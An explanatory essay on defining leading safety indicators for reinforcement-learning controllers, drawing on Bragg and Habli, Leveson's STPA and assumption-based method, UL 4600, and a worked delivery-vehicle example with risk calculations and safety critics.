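# Leading safety indicators for reinforcement learning systems that are hard to explain and constrain

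## What a leading indicator is, and why learned controllers make it hard to define

A leading safety indicator is a measurable sign, available before any harm occurs, that a system is becoming unsafe. Industries such as chemical processing have long used these indicators, and their engineers can usually list the ways a plant may fail and choose a few quantities to watch. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers apply it to cars, robots, drones and energy systems, but the possible failures of the resulting controllers are much harder to list.

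### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

RL runs as a loop. At each step the system being trained, which the literature calls the agent, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The rule that turns what the system observes into an action is its policy, and a "controller" is simply a policy in operation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts the goal compactly: find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Written out, the value of starting in state s₀ and following policy π is

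V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + R(s₁,a₁) + … + R(s_T,a_T) ],

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E averages over all the runs that the policy might produce. A value function is a learned estimate of this total, either from a situation or from an action taken in it.

For example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that takes 48 range readings as input and outputs two wheel speeds. Training rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to its goal, penalized it slightly for each step inside an unsafe zone, and penalized it a hundred times more for hitting the obstacle. One neural network learned to estimate the value of actions, and a second learned a policy from those estimates. Nobody wrote a rule for passing an obstacle, so whatever rule the trained vehicle follows is in the policy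 network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. An engineer can print out every weight without finding a recognizable reason for turning left.

### Lagging and leading indicators

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) explains basic safety terms using a conventional engineering example, a canister of compressed gas. The hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, is gas at high pressure, and the accident is a violent rupture. Manufacturers lower the risk by making the wall stronger than the expected pressure requires and by fitting a relief valve that opens before the canister is damaged.

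For pressurized canisters with relief valves, the number of ruptures per year is a lagging indicator because it measures harm that has already happened. The pressure in a canister is a leading indicator, and so is the share of relief valves that open at the right pressure in a routine test. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) ties leading indicators to the assumptions behind a design, such as the assumption that a relief valve will open in time.

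Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines the terms slightly differently. In its 2006 guide for the chemical industry, *Developing process safety indicators*, a lagging indicator shows that a desired safety outcome has failed, so a near miss counts as well as an injury. A leading indicator is a routine check that key activities happen as intended. HSE objects to relying on failure counts partly because they come too late. Chance also often decides whether a failure ends in a minor incident or a catastrophe, so a clean accident record may reflect luck. The guide therefore asks for one leading and one lagging indicator for every important safety control.

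### Bragg and Habli's safety argument

John Bragg, of the missile maker MBDA, and Ibrahim Habli, of the University of York, asked what a safety case for an RL system would look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Traditional safety cases rely on designers' predictions of how the system will behave and on constraints derived from those predictions. An RL system that keeps learning may change its behavior over time, so Bragg and Habli centered their safety argument on those changes.

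Their top-level claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a defined environment, and four smaller claims support it:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- When reward or punishment leads it to change its behaviour, it does so without introducing new hazardous behaviour. They call this safe reconfiguration.
- If it cannot reconfigure safely, it can move safely towards a fail-safe state.
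- The fail-safe state, in which the system keeps only limited functions, is itself safe.

Leading indicators support the claims about reconfiguration and the move to the fail-safe state, because both actions need a trigger. The trigger must detect that the safety constraints are becoming less effective while there is still time to respond.

Bragg and Habli outlined an argument but ran no experiments, and they left the evidence for each claim to later work. They also had in mind a system that keeps learning in use. If engineers freeze a policy before releasing it, reconfiguration happens at each retraining instead, and the warning has to come before the new version is released. The general structure of the argument is still in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also treats monitoring as the run-time part of the safety argument, with a verified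 safe controller ready to take over when running the learned one can no longer be justified.

Bragg and Habli's most important point here is that defining leading indicators depends on the ability to "understand, explain and appropriately constrain" the system's behaviour. They present this as a challenge to work on and do not argue for each verb separately. The canister example makes the claim plausible. Engineers know how canisters fail, they know that pressure causes the rupture, and they have a rated pressure to measure against. With a learned controller, each of these three is in doubt for a different reason.

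### Understanding: which failures to watch for

Someone who doesn't know how a policy works can still list hazards, such as a delivery vehicle hitting an obstacle or spending too long in an unsafe zone. But they don't have a list of the ways the policy could lead to these hazards, and without one it is unclear what to monitor.

Intuition is a poor guide to which changes will make a learned controller perform worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested RL agents trained on Atari video games on altered, mostly easier versions of those games. One alteration stopped the cars in a game where a chicken has to cross a busy road. Across 17 games, every type of agent scored markedly lower on the altered versions. More than a hundred people then played 15 games with one alteration each, after practising on the original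 for 10 to 15 minutes. People improved on 13 of the 15. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents working directly from the screen image, lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

The researchers already knew that the 15 alterations troubled most agents, so the figures don't estimate how often such failures occur, and they measure lost points rather than injuries. But anyone listing dangerous situations for a road-crossing agent would include faster cars and heavier traffic, not parked cars.

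Testing can make up for some of this. Imrie and colleagues required their vehicle to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and to collide on no more than one mission in ten. In 500 trials with random starting positions it met all three requirements. A verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

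| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions reaching the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Missions ending in collision | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The shortfall in missions completed is small enough to be chance, given 250 trials. The time in unsafe zones is more interesting. Collisions stayed within their limit, and the requirement that the vehicle clearly broke concerned a different hazard, even though closeness to the obstacle looks like a natural warning of collisions. Finding this out did not require understanding the policy, but someone had to think of starting the vehicle in an awkward place.

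A general alarm for anything unlike the training conditions is the obvious fallback for situations nobody anticipated, but not every developer has one. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) asked three practitioners about this, two of them co-authors. All three work on small drones and ground vehicles. Two described some kind of mechanism. The third had no complete answer and assumed that some anomaly detection would already be on board.

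### Explanation: cause or coincidence

The best-documented case of an indicator that would have looked fine but been uninformative comes from the game of Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces agents that work in readable stages. The agent first receives the objects on the screen, then computes relations between them, such as distances, and finally chooses an action with a decision tree, a chain of simple comparisons that a person can follow. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

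This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. Ordinary deep networks had learned to do the same. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. No one had reported this flaw before, even though the game is one of the best-known tests in the field.

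Before that test, importance maps, the standard tool for explaining such networks, had shown no sign of a problem. These maps mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, and for Pong they highlighted the ball and both paddles. A safety engineer who used "the network responds to the ball" as a sign of health would have seen a healthy reading until the collapse.

Not every indicator has to track a cause. The opponent's paddle predicts the ball very well as long as the opponent behaves as usual. But a mere correlation tends to break when circumstances change, which is also when a warning is most needed. An engineer therefore needs some reason to believe the correlation will hold, and an explanation of the controller's choices is one such reason.

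An experiment may be another. In the Pong case, the readable tree raised the suspicion, and the altered game confirmed it. Blüml and colleagues hold that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly in black-box networks. That seems right for confirming a shortcut, but finding one this way is harder because there is no limit to the possible alterations and somebody has to choose which to try.

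### Constraint: a boundary to measure from

A pressure reading is useful as a safety indicator because it can be compared with the canister's rated limit. The equivalent for a controller would be a defined set of permitted states or actions, which is difficult to specify. Imrie and colleagues observe that single state-action pairs are hard to label as safe or unsafe in RL because safety depends on the sequence of steps. For example, a left turn can be safe or deadly depending on what follows it.

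Bragg and Habli note that limiting what the system can learn might let analysts rule out some dangerous behaviours before deployment. But they warn that a tightly limited system may never discover the safest course of action, because it learns partly by making mistakes. The limits also reflect a human idea of safety that may be too pessimistic. They suggest letting the system make its mistakes in simulation, but concede that simulations differ from the real world.

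The dilemma is less severe if we separate limits on what a policy may learn from limits on what it may do. A shield is a separate safety layer that replaces a proposed action it judges unsafe. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a layer protects a system regardless of the policy. Before each action, the layer uses its own information to compute a set of admissible actions. The system carries out the policy's proposed action if it is in the set and otherwise switches to a certified fallback. The policy cannot control the motors except through this layer.

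Suppose that at step t the chance of the set containing even one unsafe action is at most α_t, and that the fallback design carries a leftover risk η. Then the chance of breaking the safety requirement at any point in T steps is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

and this holds for every possible policy, including one that engineers swap in halfway through a run. The guarantee has to cover the whole set at once. If the layer instead tests each proposal separately with a 5% error rate, a policy that keeps retrying can slip an unsafe action through. When every candidate is unsafe and the tests are independent, the chance of that is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty.

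Engineers can therefore set a fixed boundary around a policy that nobody understands or can explain, but somebody must know which actions are safe in which states of the physical system. Wan and colleagues take that knowledge as given. Their approach requires an understanding of the machine and its surroundings instead of the network. That is often a good trade, since engineers have far more practice with braking distances than with network weights.

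Sensors also limit what the layer can guarantee. If two states call for different safe decisions but produce identical sensor readings, a layer that errs at most 1% of the time cannot guarantee to admit useful actions more than 1% of the time. An over-cautious set also still blocks good actions, so Bragg and Habli's worry about pessimistic limits still applies, though less strongly.

### A controller that changes what is measured

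Even a well-chosen indicator faces two difficulties that the canister never poses. The first is that a policy shapes its own future inputs. A program that reads X-rays has no influence on which patient comes next, whereas a vehicle that turns left sees what lies to the left. In the simplest setting, where the observations reveal the full state, the formula that Murphy gives for the probability of a whole run reduces to

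π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The π terms belong to the policy and the p terms to the environment. Any change to the policy changes which situations come up, even if the environment stays the same. A distance of half a metre from an obstacle may regularly precede collisions under one policy but none under another that approaches slowly and stops. If engineers set an alarm level using the first policy's runs, that level depends on both the policy and its environment.

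The second difficulty is that retraining can change what an indicator means. A value function V_π is defined for a particular policy π, so a value of 5 before retraining and a value of 5 afterwards estimate different quantities. Patterns of activity inside the network are no more stable, because training may not reuse the same pattern for the same purpose. Physical quantities such as distance and speed keep their meaning, although what they predict may change. Bragg and Habli raise the possibility of monitoring that evolves alongside the system. Wan and colleagues derive a guarantee that holds after a change of policy without any such adjustment, but it only bounds the risk of a violation and does not warn that one is coming.

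Bragg and Habli require all three of their conditions: understanding the controller, explaining its choices and constraining what it can do. That may be too strict if engineers can find failures by testing, check causes by experiment and set limits on the machine instead of the network. It is therefore unclear which of the three conditions is necessary for an indicator that warns in time.

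## Deriving candidate indicators from hazards and assumptions

Engineers can list the assumptions they made when they approved a policy, such as how busy the site would be or which sensors would work, even if they cannot explain why the policy acts as it does. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, bases her method for finding leading indicators on such lists. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that one of these assumptions has failed or become dangerously weak.

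### Why start from assumptions

Some organizations instead measure many things and hope that some prove useful. NASA's Space Shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month shortly before the loss of Columbia in 2003. According to Leveson, none of them helped to predict the loss or reveal that the program was drifting towards higher risk.

A single sensible measurement can fail too, if people forget its purpose. The chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas release in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history, relied on a refrigeration unit to keep a toxic chemical cool. Staff turned the unit off, probably to save money, and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. If the plant had kept a list of safety assumptions that included "the refrigeration is running", turning the unit off would have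 counted as a warning.

Leveson took the idea from military planning at the research institute RAND. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar looks for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan depends on them, and vulnerable. Leveson applies the same search to the safety of engineered systems.

### From a hazard to an assumption

The method begins with the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson's analysis technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), then examines the commands that people and machines give within the system. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

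- It is missing when safety requires it.
- It is present when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about, and designers add safeguards. Every safeguard depends on assumptions, and analysts can derive candidate indicators from those assumptions.

Leveson's main example is TCAS, the device on airliners that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. One hazard is that TCAS contributes to a pilot losing control, for instance by giving a distracting instruction during takeoff. The designers therefore let pilots switch these instructions off. But switching them off creates a new danger unless pilots do it only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways. An airline can check when pilots switch the instructions off, and doing so frequently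 at cruising altitude would be a leading indicator.

Other assumptions are about the system's environment. The TCAS designers assumed that airliners fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed a maximum traffic density of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile over the following 20 years. Faster aircraft or denser traffic would undermine the device's calculations even if every part of it still worked.

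The 2002 midair collision over Überlingen, in Germany, shows what such a list might have caught. The designers of the wider system assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, and that airlines would train pilots to obey TCAS when it conflicted with instructions from the ground. Neither assumption had been true for some time at the control centre and the airline involved. Both were easy to check, but apparently nobody was assigned to check the training, or whoever was assigned wasn't doing it. This is Leveson's reading in hindsight, which makes it much easier to see which assumptions mattered.

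### Asking whether an assumption could fail

The next step is to judge each assumption's vulnerability, meaning whether it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Leveson deliberately avoids estimating the probability of failure, because such estimates have a poor record for new technology. Boeing assumed that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner would have one incident per 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. A newly trained policy has even less history to estimate from.

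Almost anything could fail, so the list could be endless. To limit it, Leveson allows analysts to treat some events as impossible for practical purposes, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft. This partly reintroduces likelihood, and she concedes that plausibility may be standing in for it. But she argues that people make smaller errors when they sort assumptions into "possible" and "impossible" than when they assign each one a probability such as 0.00000035.

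That seems right for deciding what belongs on the list, but it is less helpful for deciding when to raise an alarm, which usually requires a number.

The list of indicators can stay manageable even when the analysis finds many risks. When Leveson and colleagues analyzed a new safety authority that NASA planned after the Columbia accident, they found 250 potential risks. Most did not need continual measurement, because design changes or prepared responses could deal with them.

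### Attaching a check and an action

Leveson distinguishes three kinds of planned response:

- **Shaping actions** keep an assumption true. Examples are an interlock that forces two events into the right order, or a drying agent that keeps a tank from corroding.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. At a nuclear plant behind a sea wall, the wall is a shaping action. Arranging the power supply so that a flood cannot cut all of it is a hedging action.
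- **Signposts** are foreseeable changes that should trigger a review, such as new construction or the arrival of a new type of aircraft.

Signposts only cover changes that somebody expects, so operators also need to check the remaining assumptions from time to time. For each indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. She recommends writing the action down in advance because people tend to explain away bad news when it arrives. Two years before the Bhopal accident, an audit had reported most of the practices that led directly to it, but the company did not follow up.

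NASA's new safety authority was responsible for approving exceptions to technical requirements, and it could work only if engineers asked for approval. Engineers might bypass it if reviews were slow, so Leveson suggests tracking how long reviews take. This could reveal pressure to bypass the authority before anyone does so.

Whether an indicator is early may also depend on whom it is meant to protect. A Flight Safety Foundation (2018) presentation works through an airline example in which a pilot raises the nose when the aircraft is flying too slowly. The assumption is that training will make the pilot notice the low speed, and the indicator is a stall warning. The warning comes late for the crew in that cockpit, but a rise in stall warnings across the airline's flights is an early sign to the airline that the training isn't working.

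There is only modest evidence that the whole method works. In a trial that Leveson describes, Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to their safety system. The trial shows that a structured search can find candidates that experienced operators had missed, but not that those candidates predict anything. Leveson describes her own experience of documenting the assumptions behind TCAS as anecdotal.

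### Tying each indicator to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, applies a similar idea more strictly by requiring every "safety performance indicator" to belong to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines such an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold that determines whether a particular claim still holds.

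For example, *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) breaks down the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians into the claims that it detects them, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them. The rate of missed detections is evidence about the detection claim, and the rate at which the vehicle enters a buffer zone around pedestrians is evidence about the overall claim.

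A measurement is a safety performance indicator only if it has a claim and a threshold. Koopman and Kane point out that nobody can judge whether one camera may miss 1% of objects without knowing how well the other sensors compensate. Under this rule, NASA would have had to state what each of its 600 metrics was meant to establish, or stop counting that metric as a safety indicator.

If the indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair. But Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim can fail even while its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, a car may detect every pedestrian and still hit one because its brakes are worn.

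Some indicators do not work as alarms in a single vehicle. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single car's incident may be the one the safety case allowed for, and only data from the whole fleet can show whether there are too many.

UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators on their own. It also strongly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the harm that later occurred, and adjusting the indicators accordingly. But according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means, and the thresholds depend on that definition.

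Developers also have little evidence on which to base these thresholds. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) concluded that the link between leading indicators and actual risk was not yet established for automated vehicles and could not be known before deployment. Developers should therefore record each initial threshold as an informed guess.

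Researchers also disagree about how quickly a bad reading should count against a claim. One approach gradually updates the estimated risk with each reading. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) instead proposes rejecting the claim at once when a leading indicator fails within a set time window. Immediate rejection makes sense if waiting is dangerous, but if the indicator is noisy, an operator may abandon a sound safety case every few weeks.

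### Can the method do without the network's internals?

The TCAS example doesn't require analysts to know how the device computes its advice, and the same is true for a learned controller. They need to know which commands the policy can give, what those commands can cause and the assumptions behind the safeguards. Of Bragg and Habli's three conditions (understanding, explanation and constraint), this approach keeps only constraint, since someone still has to state the limits.

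Studies of general-purpose AI models offer some support for looking outside the network, because they describe hazards that even a complete account of the network would not reveal. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) points out that an AI may work exactly as it was trained to and still lead to hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that hazards can come from interactions between a model and the system around it.

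The method's main weakness is that it covers only the assumptions someone thought to write down. RAND's summary of *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders failed to anticipate or forgot they were making. With learned controllers, some important assumptions would seem too silly to record, such as that an agent trained on busy roads can also cross when the cars are parked.

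Explaining why a controller would give an unsafe command is also difficult. In Leveson's analysis, the usual reason is that the controller's model of the situation is wrong. The software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander registered noise from the leg sensors as a landing and shut off the engines too soon. In hand-written software, an engineer can find the lines that decide whether the craft has landed, but a trained policy has no such lines. An analyst can write "the vehicle turns into an unsafe zone" but may not know which situations would cause this.

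Researchers are still working out how well STPA applies to trained systems. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning, arguing that its steps map clearly onto traditional engineered parts but need reinterpreting for trained neural policies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the tools must change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of written procedures. It also warns that people may take passing such an analysis as proof of safety, and that this risk grows as the analysis becomes more detailed.

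One partial remedy is to make the search more thorough. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used language models to go through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong, and found them effective at exploring problems systematically. But this method only covers commands already on the diagram.

Another remedy is to watch for signs that the list of indicators is incomplete. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-indicators" for this. One is triggered when harm occurs although no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold, so it reveals the gap only after the harm. Another is triggered when a high-level claim fails while every indicator beneath it looks fine. This can reveal a gap earlier, because a high-level claim may fail without hurting anyone. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated the idea in practice.

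Incidents can also reveal a missing assumption. In *Safety-III*, Leveson gives the example of a procedure meant to prevent human error. If people repeatedly make mistakes while following it, the designers were wrong about how people behave.

None of these fully answers the objection, but the objection applies to any approach that depends on foresight. For learned controllers, the best supplement is probably to test them in difficult situations and add what the tests reveal to the list.

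### An indicator for the delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues created their simulated delivery vehicle to demonstrate AMLAS-RL, a six-stage procedure for building a safety argument for an RL component. The example contains most of what Leveson's method requires to derive leading indicators, although they did not design it for that purpose.

Two of its requirements are that at least 60% of missions succeed, meaning they reach the goal before the energy runs out, and that time in unsafe zones not exceed 20 time steps. The time limit came from a hazard review, which found that longer exposure puts the goods at substantial risk.

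In training and in the general tests, the simulator placed the vehicle, the goal, the obstacle and the unsafe zones at random. Applying the results to a real site therefore assumes that missions there start at random locations. That assumption could plausibly fail. If the obstacle is a pillar beside a loading bay, for example, a large share of missions will start next to it.

That suggests an indicator, the share p of missions that start within 0.3 metres of the obstacle. An operator can count these starts without looking inside the network, and often before the vehicle moves. The indicator also complements run-time monitors, which, according to *CUBICS* (2026), typically report whether a constraint has been violated but usually do not account for how often each type of situation occurs.

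The test results appear to supply a threshold. The success rate was 60.8% from random starts and 57.6% from starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. If a share p of missions start that close, the expected success rate in percent is

60.8(1 − p) + 57.6p = 60.8 − 3.2p.

This falls below 60 when p is greater than 0.8/3.2, or 25%. So the operator could raise an alarm when more than a quarter of missions start near the obstacle.

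### Why the 25% threshold does not hold up

The calculation treats both success rates as exact, but they come from only 500 and 250 trials. The standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how much it would vary by chance if the team repeated the tests, is

√(0.608 × 0.392/500 + 0.576 × 0.424/250) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. That is larger than the 3.2-point difference itself. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.3 to +10.7 points. If the true difference were 10.7 points and the 60.8% were exact, the threshold would be about 7%. If it were less than 0.8 points, no share of near-obstacle starts would bring the success rate below 60%. The data are compatible with either, and narrowing this down would take thousands of trials.

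The margin above 60% is no more certain, at 0.8 points with a standard error of 2.2 points. The developers' own 1,000 random trials gave 60.2%. It is therefore uncertain whether the vehicle meets the requirement even when it starts at random.

The formula also has a smaller problem. Some of the random starts must have been near the obstacle too, so 60.8% is not the success rate for distant starts. If q is the share of random starts that were near, the threshold becomes 25% + 0.75q, which is 32.5% when q is 10%.

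Collisions would not give a better threshold. These tests don't show that starting near the obstacle makes collisions more likely, though it may. The collision rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6% near the obstacle, but it was also 7.56% in the developers' own random trials.

Time in unsafe zones rose more noticeably, from an average of 15.51 steps to 23.48. The same kind of calculation gives 15.51 + 7.97p steps, which exceeds 20 when p is above 56%. But the averages were published without a measure of how much missions varied, so we cannot tell how reliable the 56% threshold is.

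More importantly, the requirement limits the time that a vehicle spends in unsafe zones, and an average of 15.51 steps reveals little about how often a mission exceeds 20. With that average, anywhere from none to 73% of missions could be over the limit. For example, if 90% of missions spent 10 steps in the zones and 10% spent 65, the average would be 15.5 and one load in ten would be at serious risk. The team should count the missions that exceed 20 steps, which requires no new trials if it kept a record of each one.

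The share of near-obstacle starts, p, is still worth tracking, but with a different threshold. The operator can compare p with the share of such starts in the random tests instead of predicting when success will drop below 60%. If p were clearly higher, the tests would no longer describe how people are using the vehicle. This conclusion is weaker than "the vehicle is now unsafe", but the available data can support it, and Leveson's method is meant to catch this kind of failed assumption.

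### A working list

Other assumptions in the example lead to indicators in the same way. The simulated vehicle always faces one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, and it uses one unit of energy per step whatever it does, whereas a real one would probably use more when it accelerates. Imrie and colleagues also mention that a policy might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage the goods depending on how the vehicle carries them. Reversing is easy to measure once someone has identified it as a possible hazard.

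*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, recommends specifying the signal, the threshold, who is responsible for each response, and the deadline for that response. The table therefore names who acts and when. Its entries are proposals that nobody has tried on the vehicle.

The last row adapts the meta-indicator of Ratiu and colleagues. It would not work with the current policy, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 60.8% would fall below 60% in about two out of five batches of 100 missions. The team would first have to train a policy with a success rate further above 60%.

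| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions start in positions like those in the random tests | Share of missions starting within 0.3 m of the obstacle | Clearly above the share in the random tests | Operator moves vehicles away from the obstacle before the next mission; test team runs more trials from close starts |
| The vehicle leaves unsafe zones before the goods are at risk | Steps spent in unsafe zones so far on this mission | 20 minus the longest time needed to leave a zone | A simple backup controller immediately drives the vehicle out |
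| Few or no missions exceed the zone limit | Share of missions with more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | A limit that the safety team sets before release | Operator inspects the goods after each such mission; safety team suspends deliveries if the share passes the limit |
| The vehicle uses one unit of energy per step | Measured energy use per step | Consistently above one unit | Operator shortens routes the same day; test team repeats the trials with the measured figure |
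| The site has one obstacle and eight unsafe zones | Planned or observed changes to the site (a signpost) | Any additional obstacle or zone | Site manager halts missions until the safety team has repeated the hazard review and tests |
| The goods tolerate the way the vehicle drives | Share of distance driven in reverse | A limit based on how the vehicle carries the goods | Operator secures the goods before the next trip; developers revise the reward before retraining |
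| The list of assumptions is complete | Mission success while every other indicator is within its threshold | Below 60%, once the policy has more margin | Safety team looks for the missing assumption before the next release |

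## Measuring how close the system is to an unsafe state

The working list for the delivery vehicle mostly covers how people use it and how its missions turn out. An operator also needs to know how close the vehicle is to an accident right now. The obvious measure is a physical margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Physical margins are easy to calculate because they require no knowledge of the policy, but for the same reason they don't account for what the policy will do next.

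### Distance and time to collision

Distance alone ignores speed, so traffic engineers often use time to collision, which John Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time until two vehicles collide if both keep their present speed and path. For one vehicle following another,

time to collision = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed).

A gap of 20 metres that closes at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds.

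Time to collision can miss danger because it assumes that speeds stay constant. Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second with 5 metres between them are not getting closer, so their time to collision is infinite. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the other does not react, they collide after √(2 × 5/6), or about 1.3 seconds.

*A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* (Antonsson, 2024) lists further faults in existing measures. Time to collision falls to zero whether one car nudges another or hits it at 70 miles per hour. Counting hard braking is also unreliable, because a skilled driver brakes hard for a child who runs into the road, while a careless driver may collide without braking hard. Antonsson's company is promoting its own measure, so it has an interest in finding fault with the others, but these faults follow from the measures' definitions.

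There are many alternative measures. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 of them, published between 1967 and 2022, in up to 51 variants. The study covered only the simple case of one vehicle following another on a straight road, using recordings of both normal driving and dangerous incidents. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), pairs of measures scored 0.650 on average. The study used the measures to score recorded drives, not to raise alarms, but anyone choosing a margin for an alarm can choose from the same measures.

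The measures also differ in what they assume will happen next. Time to collision assumes a single future in which no vehicle changes speed. The Instantaneous Safety Metric, from the US road safety regulator, includes every position the vehicles could reach and checks whether those regions overlap. The first leaves out too many futures, while the second includes so many that it almost always finds a possible overlap in dense traffic. For a trained controller, a natural compromise is to weight each future by how likely it is under the current policy.

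### The chance of failure within h steps

Let F_h(s) be the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within the next h steps if it starts in state s and follows its current policy π. With no steps left, F₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. An unsafe state keeps the value 1 for every h. For any other state,

F_h(s) = Σ P_π(s′|s) · F_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. P_π(s′|s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ in one step. It combines the policy's choice of action with the response of the surroundings:

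P_π(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) · p(s′|s,a),

summed over the actions a. In words, the risk over h steps is the average risk over h − 1 steps from wherever the system goes next.

A vehicle might, for example, have four states: Far from an obstacle, Near it, Goal and Crash. A run ends at Goal or Crash. From Far, the vehicle stays Far with probability 0.7, moves to Near with probability 0.2 and reaches Goal with probability 0.1. From Near, it returns to Far with probability 0.5, stays Near with probability 0.3 and moves to Crash with probability 0.2.

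Over one step, the risk is 0 from Far and 0.2 from Near. Over two steps it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from Far and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.26 from Near. Over three steps,

F₃(Far) = 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.080

F₃(Near) = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.2 = 0.298.

Now suppose engineers retrain the policy, and the new one crashes from Near with probability 0.3 and stays in Near with probability 0.2. Everything else is the same.

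| Steps ahead | Far, old policy | Near, old policy | Far, new policy | Near, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.260 | 0.060 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.298 | 0.114 | 0.402 |
| No limit | 0.364 | 0.545 | 0.429 | 0.643 |

The obstacle has not moved and the distance sensor gives the same readings, so a physical margin would not change. But an operator using the old table would read 0.298 for Near when the true figure is 0.402. The risk from Far has also risen by more than 40%, even though the vehicle behaves as before in Far. F_h is specific to one policy, so engineers have to recompute it after each retraining.

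The table also shows why the choice of h matters. With h = 1, the risk from Far is zero, so the indicator gives no warning until the vehicle is already Near. With no limit on h, the risk from Near is only 1.5 times the risk from Far, because a vehicle that is Far now may well be Near later. With h = 3, the ratio is 3.7. A sensible starting point for h is the time a response takes, plus some margin.

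### Learning the risk from experience

Nobody has a table of transition probabilities for a real drone, but the recursion has the same form as the one for an ordinary value function. If the system scores 1 when it first enters an unsafe state and 0 at every other step, its expected total score is the probability of failure. RL methods that learn values can therefore learn F_h without this table, and researchers call the learned function a safety critic.

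The critic learns from single steps. After a move from s to s′, training shifts the estimate for s towards 1 if s′ is unsafe. Otherwise it shifts the estimate towards the current estimate for s′ with one step fewer to go. Over many runs, high estimates spread backwards from crashes to the states that tend to precede them. A critic may use a discount instead of a fixed horizon. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a crash ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and the output is no longer a plain probability.

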